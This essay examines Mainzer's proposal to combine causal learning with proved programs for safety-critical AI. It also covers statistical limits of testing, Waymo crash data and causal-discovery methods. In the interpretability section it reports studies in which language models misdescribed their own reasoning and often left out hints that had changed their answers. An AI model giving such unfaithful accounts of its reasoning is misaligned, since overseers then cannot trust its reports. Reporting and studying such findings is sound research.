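# Combining causal learning, certified programs, model-based testing and theorem proving for safer AI

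## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Engineers build most current AI systems by machine learning. They fit a model with many adjustable numbers, usually a neural network, to a large body of examples, then use it to produce answers for new cases. Nobody writes down the rules that lead from a case to an answer. This hardly matters for film recommendations, but it matters a great deal in safety-critical systems, which can kill, injure or cause grave damage if they fail. Examples include self-driving cars and programs that set radiation doses.

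Makers of conventional software have older methods for such systems. In model-based testing, they generate tests and the expected results from an explicit model of the required behaviour. In theorem proving, they derive a program's correctness from axioms by rules that a computer checks. Statisticians and computer scientists have separately developed causal learning, which uses data and assumptions to infer which variables cause which. Around 2019 Klaus Mainzer, a philosopher of science at the Technical University of Munich, proposed combining all of these with machine learning. He named the parts, gave reasons for wanting them and sketched how they might fit together, but his proposal did not include a built system.

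### The argument of 2019

In his 2019 slides, *From Proof Theory to Proof Assistants*, Mainzer began his argument with three disasters that he blamed on unverified software: the Therac-25 radiation machine, which killed patients with massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, the loss of an Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, and the Boeing 737 Max. None of these machines learned its behaviour from data, so they support verifying ordinary programs, but extending the case to neural networks requires a further step.

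Mainzer objects that large neural networks are black boxes. They have so many parameters that nobody can trace an output back to its causes, and correlations in the training data are no substitute for an explanation. He asks who should be responsible when a self-driving car has an accident, and how many real accidents it would take to teach such a car to drive. Statistical machine learning works, he writes, "but we can't understand the underlying reasoning". He also calls it "akin to testing", which is not enough for safety-critical systems. He concludes that developers should combine causal learning with certified programs, meaning programs that have been proved correct.

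That version doesn't include model-based testing. Mainzer repeats the argument in a second set of slides from the same year, *From Proof Theory to Machine Learning*, and expands the conclusion to "certified programs of model-based testing, satisfaction techniques, and theorem proving". By "satisfaction techniques" he probably means satisfiability solving, the automated search for values that make a logical formula true.

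The second set also ranks the methods by what Mainzer calls degrees of certification, from ad hoc testing at the bottom, through "anti-model-based" testing (which he does not define) and model-based testing, to theorem proving at the top. In model-based testing, a tool derives inputs from a model of the design, runs the system on them and compares each output with what the model allows. A system that passes every generated test counts as correct, which is a weaker standard than proof. But Mainzer concedes that proof assistants, which are programs for writing proofs and checking them mechanically, have only "restricted practical applications", such as a Paris metro line, and do not cope with the growing complexity of industrial software. He also wants developers to weigh security against cost, for instance delivery time against market value. He seems to expect that model-based testing is the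 method industry can afford.

### The terms

**Statistical learning** fits a model to data so that it predicts well on new data of the same kind. The data are pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where x might be an image of a lymph node and y the label "healthy" or "cancer". In the definition Mainzer uses, one unknown random process with probability distribution P(X, Y) generated all the pairs independently. The learner tries to recover a feature of P. In regression this is the expected output for a given input, f(x) = E[Y | X = x]; in classification it is the most likely label, f(x) = argmax_y P(Y = y | X = x). Mainzer cites pathologists at Harvard who used machine learning to raise the accuracy of tissue diagnosis from 96% to 99.5%. But what the learner recovers is specific to P. If the hospital buys a new scanner, the images come from a different distribution (a distribution shift), and the old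 accuracy figure is no longer reliable.

A **specification** is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. For a program that sorts a list, a first attempt might require the output to be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, so the specification needs a second clause requiring the output to contain exactly the items of the input. Correctness is therefore always relative to what somebody wrote down, and Mainzer accordingly defines a program as correct if one can verify that it follows a given specification. Two clauses are enough to specify sorting, but nobody has a comparable specification for "recognise a pedestrian", which is a large part of why engineers turned to learning from examples.

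**Testing and proof** differ in how many cases they cover. Let p be a program and S(x, p(x)) the statement that its output for input x meets the specification. Running n tests establishes S for x₁, …, xₙ, while a proof establishes it for all x. Testing every input can be impractical even for a tiny program. One that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, which would take more than 580 years to test at a billion per second. Formal verification covers every input by reasoning about the program's structure instead of running it. However, the proof applies to a mathematical model of the program, so the guarantee no longer holds where the real machine departs from that model, for example because of a faulty sensor.

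A **causal model** represents which variables bring about which, and so predicts the effect of changing one. The standard form, which Mainzer takes from a 2017 textbook by Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf, is the structural causal model. It has one assignment per variable, Xⱼ := fⱼ(PAⱼ, Nⱼ), where PAⱼ are the direct causes ("parents") of Xⱼ and the Nⱼ are independent noise terms. Take rain R, windscreen wipers W and braking distance B:

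- R := N_R
- W := f(R, N_W)
- B := g(R, N_B)

Rain is a confounder here, a common cause that makes wipers and braking distance correlate though neither affects the other. In observed traffic, cars with moving wipers take longer to stop, which is useful for prediction. An intervention that switches the wipers on, written do(W = on), replaces the second line by W := on and leaves the other two unchanged. The wipers then have no effect on braking distance, so P(B | do(W = on)) = P(B). A purely statistical model contains only the joint distribution of R, W and B, which is not enough to distinguish seeing the wipers on from switching them on.

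Every structural causal model fixes one distribution over the observed variables, but different models can produce the same data. Causal learning therefore needs assumptions that the data do not supply. Mainzer (2025), in the book chapter *Grenzen der KI*, says that it presupposes laws and structural assumptions from the field in question, such as physics or cell biology, and that people check these by experiment. He places the dispute about causation in the eighteenth century, when Hume held that the mind only associates impressions that regularly occur together. Mainzer sides with Kant, who held that causal laws are hypotheses that reason forms and experiment tests.

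### Two meanings of "certified"

In the slides, a certified program is one with a machine-checked proof that it meets its specification. Outside logic and computer science, "certified" usually means that an authority or auditor has decided that a product meets a standard. This regulatory certification need not involve a proof. Aviation authorities had certified the 737 Max before it crashed. Auditors can also approve a learned system because it reaches a required minimum performance in statistical tests on freshly sampled data. A program can have a correct proof without any authority or auditor having approved it.

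Mainzer has an interest in both meanings of certification. Springer published the English edition of his introductory book, *Artificial intelligence* (2019), in October 2019. In the foreword, he calls it "a plea for certification and verification of AI-programs" and says he sits on a body that is working with the German economics ministry and the standards institute DIN on a roadmap for AI certification, which is certification by standard. The scale in the slides makes the term less clear still, because it treats testing as a lower degree of certification, while under the strict definition a program that has only passed tests is not certified at all. A reader may therefore assume that "certified AI" is backed by a mathematical proof when it is backed only by an inspection report.

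### From the book to the later papers

Mainzer first took up the safety of AI algorithms at length in the second German edition of the same book, *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2019), which has a chapter of about twenty pages titled "How safe is artificial intelligence?". His strongest wording of the causal half of the argument is in the foreword to the English edition, where he writes that statistical learning "must be overcome by causal learning". In the slides he takes a milder position, wanting to combine the two and still use statistics for what it does well. This position is easier to defend because causal learning itself starts from statistical data.

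Mainzer returned to the safety question in *Wie sicher ist KI?* ("How safe is AI?", 2020), a paper for the fiftieth annual meeting of the German Informatics Society. In *Grenzen der KI* ("Limits of AI"), a book with the same German title as the 2025 chapter, Mainzer and the logician Reinhard Kahle (2022) divide the field into symbolic AI, which draws conclusions by logical rules, and subsymbolic AI, which learns patterns from large amounts of data. They place above both hybrid AI, which combines learning algorithms with logical and knowledge-based methods. Proof and learning are thus two halves of a general design for intelligent systems, and safety is one of several reasons for wanting it.

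In a handbook chapter, *Statistisches und kausales Lernen im Machine Learning*, Mainzer (2024) shifts the emphasis again, this time to capability. Mainzer classes statistical learning as weak AI, of a sort that even simple organisms achieve, and presents causal learning as a first step towards strong AI. Even if the claim is true, it may do nothing for safety, because a system that better understands the effects of its actions is more capable of harm as well as good.

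The 2025 chapter tightens the original argument. Mainzer writes that testing reveals only the errors that testers happen to find. Ruling errors out in principle would require formally verifying the neural network and the causal processes underlying it. Machine learning should therefore be combined with proof assistants and causal learning; the conclusion no longer includes model-based testing. Mainzer also writes that ChatGPT cannot do the simplest mathematics or write programs, and only recombines stored fragments. That judgement is out of date for the AI systems of 2026, but the safety argument still holds because it never depended on the systems being incompetent. It directly concerns very capable systems that fail once in a million cases for reasons nobody can reconstruct.

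### The premises

Stated in full, the argument has seven premises. The first four are on the slide. The conclusion also depends on the other three, which Mainzer supports elsewhere in the slides and in the later texts.

1. Statistical machine learning works, in that it predicts well on further data of the same kind.
2. People cannot follow the reasoning by which a large trained network reaches its output.
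3. Learning from data is akin to testing.
4. Testing is not enough for safety-critical systems.
5. A causal model supplies the explanation that correlations lack, and with it a basis for assigning responsibility.
6. A machine-checked proof covers every case within the specification, including those nobody tried.
7. Developers can join causal learning and proof in one system that still does the job for which they wanted machine learning.

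Therefore safety-critical AI should combine causal learning with certified programs.

The claim that testing is not enough has good outside support. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) draws on the classical engineering of dangerous systems and argues that testing alone is insufficient where people need very high confidence. The comparison of learning with testing is less exact. A tester tries a finished program on some cases, whereas a learning algorithm uses the cases to choose the program. A model's success on the examples that shaped it is weaker evidence than success on fresh ones, because the model may have fitted accidents of the sample. If anything, then, the comparison overstates the evidence that learning provides. It is fair once developers evaluate the trained model on data they held back, since that is testing.

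The list contains two separate complaints, that nobody understands the network and that nobody has covered all the cases. Either problem can occur without the other, since an opaque network might have a proved bound on its output, and a program that anyone can read might still be wrong. Causal learning addresses the first complaint and proof addresses the second, so if one remedy failed, there would still be reason to use the other.

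The four premises on the slide show that something is missing, but they do not establish the conclusion by themselves. One could respond by keeping learned components out of safety-critical systems, or by letting a learned component propose actions while a small proved program blocks the dangerous ones. Neither requires a causal model. The specific recommendation depends on the last three premises, which are also the least secure.

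The causal part of the proposal is also ambiguous, because a causal model could describe either the world in which the system acts or the system itself. Mainzer means a model of the world when he writes in 2025 that causal relations depend on the laws of physics or of cell growth, but a model of the system when he asks for "accountability of neural networks with causal models". A hospital could have an excellent causal model of tumours and still not know why its network flagged a given scan.

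To join the parts, Mainzer offers a diagram in which a causal model learned from a car's recorded driving "should imply" the traffic rules. He also claims that one could "in principle" verify neural networks by treating them as automata. The one proof he works through in the slides concerns a circuit that switches data between four inputs and four outputs, and no part of that circuit was learned from data.

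## What statistical evidence can show about a learned system

Two of Mainzer's premises are empirical: that testing is not enough for safety-critical systems, and that people cannot follow a large network's reasoning. Whether testing is enough depends on how rare failures must be. Nobody could run enough tests to show that a system meets an aviation safety target, but robotaxis have now driven far enough to settle some questions about road safety that seemed unanswerable ten years ago.

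### The bound for failure-free trials

Suppose a system fails in each trial with probability p, the trials are independent, and p never changes. A trial might be a mile of driving, an hour of flight or one medical scan. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen no failures wants to rule out a failure rate of p or worse, with at most a 5% risk of passing a system that bad. So n has to satisfy

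(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which means n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3. The tester therefore needs about 3/p trials without a failure for 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing that a program fails less than once in a thousand cases takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. For 99% confidence, the tester needs about 4.6/p.

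A system can be better than required and still fail to satisfy the rule. With a true failure rate of p/2, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3/p trials without a failure, and with a rate of p/10 it has a 74% chance. Each failure also increases the number of trials needed, to about 4.7/p after one failure and 7.8/p after three.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applied this to self-driving cars. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so p is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, and a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. This would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Showing that a fleet is 20% better than human drivers is much harder, because the tester must tell two similar rates apart. A test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference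 would need about 11 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars five centuries.

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, which makes them much easier to study. Kalra and Paddock put the failure-free distance for injuries at 3.9 million miles, and the distance needed to show a 20% improvement at 161 million. They conclude that developers cannot establish the cars' safety by test-driving before release.

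By the same formula, showing that a system meets an aviation target of one failure in a billion hours takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years for a single machine. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) made this case for flight software at NASA more than twenty years before the RAND report. Its worked example sets a stricter target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. Engineers running 10,000 copies of such a system side by side would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

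Tracking how fast a program improves as engineers remove bugs may not spare them the long wait. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which removing six bugs cut one program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to under 0.1%. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target once engineers had removed 23 bugs. But the remaining bugs would be so rare that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

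The argument for redundancy assumes that programs fail independently. If three separately written programs vote on each output, and each fails independently on one in a million inputs, two will rarely fail together. Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, and found far more shared failures than independent programs would have. Butler and Finelli point out that measuring shared failures directly takes as much testing as measuring the whole system. A car maker that backs up one neural network with another has the same problem, and it is probably worse if both networks learned from the same recordings.

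Their argument also limits what anyone can claim for formal verification. In this range of reliability, no experiment could show that proved programs fail less often than others, because it could not count the failures of either. The case for proof therefore has to rest on what a proof establishes rather than on a track record.

Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise found that people can scientifically justify only "relatively modest" claims of reliability. Researchers in the two fields have not always read each other's work. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, complained that the RAND work mentions neither Butler and Finelli nor a similar paper by Littlewood and Strigini. In the same exchange, the engineer Phil Koopman called the RAND paper dated and pointed to later work on the limits of such calculations.

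### The robotaxi record

Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet of a hundred test cars. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, now runs a commercial service, and by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, enough to compare injury rates directly. They drove those miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

Waymo publishes the comparison itself. It takes its own crashes from the reports that US regulators require, and human drivers' crashes from police records in the same counties. The human figures exclude freeways and give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. About a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them.

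On these figures, Waymo cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. Crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle also fell by 82%. Crashes with a serious injury or a death fell by 95%, with about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. This last estimate is less certain because the count is so small. The exact 95% limits for a count of three are 0.6 and 8.8, which put the reduction between 85% and 99% if the human benchmark is right. For all injury crashes, the same calculation gives 79% to 85%.

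The gain varies a good deal by type of crash. These are Waymo's figures for the main types of crash with a reported injury:

| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | −82% |
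| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Rear-end crashes improved least, probably because a careful car can still be in front of a careless driver.

A company's account of its own safety needs checking, and peer review has provided some of that for Waymo. Its researchers published a study of 56.7 million miles in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. The study found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer intersection crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*.

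Better evidence came in July 2026 from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. Its researchers read the crash narratives and kept only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. They found 64 such Waymo crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower. Allowing for random variation in a count of 64, the reduction could be roughly 60% to 76%. Waymo cars also rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did.

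Insurance claims are consistent with the crash reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. Older cars in the human fleet explain little of the difference, because the reductions were still 86% and 90% against human drivers in the latest vehicles with modern driver assistance.

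Other operators publish too little mileage data to compare crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) instead compares the share of crashes of each type, which doesn't require mileage. Jang used a language model to sort the operators' crash narratives into the categories of a national police-report survey. Of the 828 usable incidents in the years the survey covers, 456 or 576 were driverless, depending on the definition. Under the wider definition, the share of single-vehicle crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share, and the share of turns across the path of an oncoming vehicle was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share. In the more severe rear-end crashes, the driverless car struck the other vehicle at 0.121 times the human ratio (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23).

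The rear-end result also holds without the dominant operator, at 0.143, but the interval then runs from 0 to 0.45. The result on turns is less secure because it relies on the language model's sorting, which matched the structured records only 74% of the time across all crash types. The operators also write the narratives. In 26 crashes, the damage showed that the driverless car was the striker, but the language model classified only 7 of them that way. Jang therefore used the structured records for the rear-end comparison.

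Jang's most important caution is that about half of the driverless cars that crashed were empty, so they had no occupants to injure, whereas a human-driven car always has a driver. Some injury occurred in 28% of the driverless crashes that Jang compared and 66% of the human ones, but the driverless figure rises to 44% when only occupied cars are counted. Empty cars thus explain about 42% of the gap in severity. They must also account for some of the reduction in Waymo's injury figures, although a service that sends empty cars across town does spare the people who would have been in them. The IIHS crash rate depends less on who was in the car, which may be one reason its reduction is smaller.

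The combined evidence is strong that Waymo's cars crash less often than the average human driver on the streets where they work. It does not compare them with a sober, attentive driver, because nobody knows how many miles such people drive. For injuries at human rates, enough driving can show whether a system is safer, so the premise that testing is not enough is too broad.

This evidence came late, however. Waymo drove nearly all of these miles on public roads, among the public, and the first passengers had no such record to rely on. Waymo says the record does not establish that a car is safe enough to release. To establish that, it relies on a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence that it assembles before release.

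It is still unsettled how Waymo's death rate compares with that of human drivers. Waymo has driven 271.3 million miles, almost the 275 million in the RAND report, but that figure applies only if nobody has died. One death would raise it to about 435 million, and Waymo's category of serious crashes does not separate deaths from serious injuries. The RAND benchmark also covers all American roads, including freeways and rural highways that Waymo's comparison leaves out.

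### Updates, new cities and recalls

The formula assumes that p never changes. A software update can change it, and strictly speaking the count then goes back to zero. In practice nobody discards the old record, since the new version is usually much like the old. But the mileage cannot justify the judgement that the two versions are alike. If engineers could show that an update altered only one component, the evidence about the others would carry over. This is hard to show for a neural network, because retraining can change its parameters throughout.

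Waymo's mileage gives an idea of how long this takes. In its four older markets, its cars covered about 92 million miles in the first half of 2026, or about 15 million a month. If a new version drove for a month at that pace without a serious crash, the rule of three would put its serious-crash rate below 0.20 per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers. A month is therefore barely enough to show that a version with no serious crashes is no worse than a human driver at avoiding serious injury. To show the same for deaths, at the RAND benchmark, one version would have to run unchanged for a year and a half without killing anyone.

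A new city has a similar effect, because the trials no longer come from the same conditions. Even human crash rates vary widely between places. In Waymo's benchmarks, human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. But Collision Repair Mag notes that the Austin figure rests on only about 555,000 miles. At the study's average rate, human drivers would have two or three crashes over that distance, so one crash more or less would change the result greatly.

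Good results in a new city can also mislead. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, where it has driven 8.6 million miles without one. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, with a 15% chance of having none by luck alone. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten over Waymo's distance, so luck does not plausibly explain why Waymo had none. Waymo suspended service in Atlanta when its cars could not handle floods, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). Its earlier record gave little warning of this kind of problem.

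Crash counts can also miss dangerous behavior. In May 2025 Waymo recalled 1,212 cars whose software could drive them into gates and chains. In December it recalled more than 3,000 because they could drive past stopped school buses with flashing lights. Waymo reported no injuries from either fault, so neither appears in the injury statistics, though the second could easily have killed a child. The Austin school district reported further violations after Waymo had sent out a fix. Unlike human mistakes, these faults affect every car with the same software, so a thousand cars making the same mistake in the same situation provide far fewer than a thousand independent trials.

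### How much of a network's reasoning people can recover

Interpretability researchers try to explain a network's behavior, such as why a self-driving car passed a school bus, by studying what happens inside the network. The most detailed work so far has been on language models, the networks behind chatbots.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku produced particular answers. They built a substitute for parts of the network out of "features", units that respond to recognisable things such as a place or a rhyme, and mapped which features influenced which others. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activated features for Texas before answering Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered Sacramento, which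 is evidence that these features helped cause the answer and were not just correlated with it.

Researchers can now follow some of a large network's reasoning. But the method gave them a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and a short prompt could take hours of human work. Each account also covers a single prompt, so as evidence of safety the method has the same weakness as testing. A hundred traced answers are only a sample of a hundred, and the next input may take a different route through the network.

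A system's explanation of its own reasoning is easier to obtain, but may be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku added 36 and 59 using two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. It had presumably learned that explanation from human-written text.

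Models that write out their reasoning before they answer are somewhat better at reporting what influenced the answer, but they don't do so reliably. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and picked out the cases where a hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. A written chain of reasoning can therefore reveal a fault in a model, but a chain that shows no fault is poor evidence that the model has none.

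Mainzer wants explanations of the world as well as of the network, but a network can succeed without providing them. In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart (2025) asks whether networks that forecast the weather almost as well as a leading conventional model, with almost no meteorology built in, help anyone understand why it rained. According to Beisbart, to understand something a person must have an explanation that is at least roughly correct, accept it with good reason, and be able to draw inferences from it, such as what would have happened in slightly different conditions.

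A network's forecast fails at the first step unless the network contains an explanation, and scientists typically do not know whether it does. They cannot accept or use an explanation they have not found. Beisbart allows for a more optimistic view, defended by the philosopher Emily Sullivan, that scientists can learn about the world from opaque models. They can do this by investigating further and using the network as one source of information among others. But then the explanation comes from the investigation, not from an accurate forecast alone.

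### Reliability without explanation

Some philosophers think the demand for explanation is a mistake. Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine has never met the standard that critics want to impose on machines. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and lithium still has no agreed mechanism. They were right to use both, because the evidence showed that patients got better. But plausible theories about mechanisms have often led doctors to harmful treatments. Insisting on a system that people can understand may lead to more deaths if an opaque one is more accurate. London wants regulators to limit each system to tasks in which it has proved accurate and reliable.

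This is persuasive for many uses. Someone choosing between a robotaxi with 80% fewer injury crashes and a human driver who can explain every decision should probably take the robotaxi. *Deep Learning and Knowledge* (2024) gives a reason why performance can be enough. It distinguishes knowing how to do something from "knowledge with a rationale", which comes with a theory that explains it. We find out whether a girl can play the piano by asking her to play, whether or not she can state the rules. The paper argues that deep networks have this practical knowledge but generally lack knowledge with a rationale.

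But the same paper uses an example from Leibniz to show what a rationale adds. The ancients had seen day follow night within every twenty-four hours, without exception, but would have been wrong to expect this everywhere, because in the far north the sun can stay up or down for weeks. More observations from Greece and Rome would not have revealed the exception. Astronomy explains why the rule holds and where it stops holding. A mileage record from dry cities has much the same limitation as the ancients' observations when the cars reach a city that floods.

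The comparison with medicines is weaker than it looks for two more reasons. Aspirin stays the same from year to year, so evidence about it accumulates, whereas a developer can change a driving system every few weeks, and evidence about the old version may not apply to the new one. Drug trials also assign treatments at random, which makes them interventions in the causal-model sense. A hospital that tests a network on old records observes only correlations, which may not hold once it installs a new scanner.

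London accepts an unexplained system only if somebody has proved it reliable. By the rule of three, statistical evidence can do this for injuries on city streets, where failures are common enough to count. It cannot do so for a system that must fail less than once in a billion hours, so the analogy with aspirin does not justify using an unexplained system there. Even where the statistics are good, engineers need explanations to make repairs. The Austin school district could count the buses that Waymo's cars had passed, but nobody could tell from the count which part of the software to change.

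## How causal models are learned from data

An engineer who wants to stop a car from passing school buses has to know what would happen if she changed some part of the software. Mainzer expects a causal model learned from recordings of the car's driving to predict this. But the recordings show only what happened while nobody was experimenting, so predicting the effect of a change also requires assumptions, which cause most of the difficulties.

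### Seeing and doing

In the earlier structural causal model, rain R sets both the windscreen wipers W and the braking distance B. Its graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, W ← R → B. The arrows must not form a loop. They show which variables enter each assignment, but not how those variables determine the result.

If the noise terms are independent, the graph also fixes how the joint probability splits into factors, with one factor per assignment:

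P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | pa₁) × … × P(xₙ | paₙ)

An intervention replaces one assignment, so it removes one factor and leaves the others alone. This is enough to predict the effects of some interventions from data in which nobody intervened. Suppose Z affects both X and Y, and X also affects Y. The factors are P(z), P(x | z) and P(y | x, z). Setting X to x removes P(x | z), and summing over z gives the adjustment formula:

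P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

For cases in which X merely happened to be x, the probability is instead

P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z | x)

The two differ only in their weights, because observing that X = x is evidence about Z, but setting X to x is not.

An invented example shows how much the weights can matter. Half of all trips are foggy. Drivers switch on a braking aid in 90% of foggy trips and 10% of clear ones. Over 10,000 trips, the counts are:

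| Weather | Braking aid | Trips | Collisions | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | on | 4,500 | 450 | 10% |
| Fog | off | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| Clear | on | 500 | 5 | 1% |
| Clear | off | 4,500 | 90 | 2% |

With the aid on, cars collide on 455 of 5,000 trips, or 9.1%. With it off, they collide on 190 of 5,000, or 3.8%. The aid looks harmful, even though it halves the collision rate in both kinds of weather, because drivers mostly use it in fog. The adjustment formula gives fog and clear weather a weight of one half each:

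- P(collision | do(on)) = 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1% = 5.5%
- P(collision | do(off)) = 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 2% = 11%

A driver who went by the raw figures would switch off a device that halves her risk.

The formula is valid if Z meets two conditions, which Judea Pearl called the back-door criterion. No variable in Z may be an effect of X, and Z must block every path between X and Y that starts with an arrow into X. Holding Z fixed then removes all the correlation between X and Y that doesn't come from X's effect on Y. Every value of X must also occur at every value of Z. If the aid switched itself on whenever there was fog, the table would have no foggy trips without it, so there would be no rate for such trips to put in the formula. Self-driving software tends to create this gap, since it usually does the same thing in the same conditions.

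Z must not be an effect of X, and the same table shows why if "fog" is replaced with "following the car in front closely" and every number is kept. Suppose that drivers with the aid on come to rely on it and so follow closely on 90% of trips, compared with 10% for drivers with it off. Close following is now an effect of the aid, so the raw comparison of 9.1% with 3.8% is the correct one. The same 10,000 trips show that the aid halves the risk under one graph and more than doubles it under the other, and nothing in the table indicates which graph is right.

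A careless choice of records can cause a similar error. If the car saved a recording only when the aid was on or a collision occurred, every saved trip with the aid off would end in a collision, and the aid would look far more effective than it is.

### What independence tests can recover

In the fog example, the graph came from common sense, since braking aids don't cause fog. Causal discovery is the attempt to recover the graph from data. The oldest approach looks at which variables are independent of each other, and under what conditions.

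In the chain X → Y → Z, the variable X affects Z only through Y. The joint probability is P(x) P(y | x) P(z | y). By Bayes' rule, P(x) P(y | x) equals P(y) P(x | y), so the same distribution can be written as P(y) P(x | y) P(z | y). This is the factorisation of a fork, X ← Y → Z, in which Y causes both X and Z. A fork can produce any distribution that a chain can, so no number of observations can distinguish them. In both graphs, X and Z are correlated but become independent among cases with the same value of Y. Researchers call such graphs Markov equivalent.

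In a collider, X → Y ← Z, the causes X and Z are independent but become dependent once Y is known. For example, if ice and worn tyres both cause skids and are otherwise unrelated, they are independent over all trips. Among trips on which the car skidded, they are dependent, because if there was no ice, worn tyres probably caused the skid. This pattern lets an algorithm find the direction of some arrows without an experiment.

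Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour published the PC algorithm, named after their first names, in 1991. To illustrate how it works, let the variables be ice I, worn tyres T, skidding S and collision C, where skids cause collisions.

1. The algorithm starts by linking every pair of variables, without directions.
2. It tests each linked pair for independence, first with nothing held fixed, then holding one neighbouring variable fixed, then two, and so on. When it finds independence, it removes the link and notes which variables it was holding fixed. Here it removes I–T at once, and removes I–C and T–C after holding S fixed.
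3. It looks for triples in which two unlinked variables share a neighbour. If it did not need that neighbour to make the pair independent, the triple is a collider. Ice and tyres were independent without S, so the algorithm draws I → S ← T.
4. It directs any remaining link for which one direction would create a loop or a collider that step 3 ruled out. An arrow from C to S would make S a collider between I and C. But holding S fixed made I and C independent, so the arrow must run from S to C.

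In this case the algorithm recovers the whole graph. It does much worse on the earlier examples. For rain, wipers and braking distance, it finds the links W–R–B but not their directions, because the data fit equally well with a world in which wipers cause rain. For fog, aid and collisions, it removes no links, because every pair remains correlated whatever it holds fixed. All six ways of drawing the three arrows without a loop are still possible.

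### Settling a direction

With only two variables, there is no third variable to hold fixed. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025) notes that P(x) P(y | x) and P(y) P(x | y) fit the data equally well, so the direction of causation has to come from an assumption or from outside knowledge.

One such assumption is additive noise, meaning that Y = f(X) + N, where the noise N is independent of the cause X. To test it, the analyst predicts Y from X, checks whether the errors are independent of X, and then repeats the test with X and Y swapped. Usually the errors are independent of the predictor in at most one direction.

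Two coin flips show how an additive-noise model can reveal causal direction. Heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, X is the first coin, and Y is the total of both. Then Y = X + N, where N is the second coin, and the difference Y − X is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever X is. When predicting X from Y, a total of 0 or 2 determines X exactly, but a total of 1 leaves both values of X equally likely. The size of the error now depends on Y, so no additive-noise model runs from Y to X, and the method correctly identifies X as the cause.

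The trick fails when f is linear and both X and the noise are Gaussian (bell-shaped), because both directions then pass. It works when the noise in a linear model is not Gaussian, and a family of algorithms called LiNGAM uses this.

*Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald, 2026) compares the two approaches in a simulation on linear models with 50 variables. When the true graph was one long chain, 50 different graphs fitted the independences equally well. An algorithm that can only identify such a group of graphs found the right links but directed them at random, and a LiNGAM method beat it. On randomly drawn graphs, where the independences left few directions open, the same algorithm beat the LiNGAM method, even though the data met all of LiNGAM's assumptions. The best method therefore depends on the shape of the graph, which the user does not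 know in advance.

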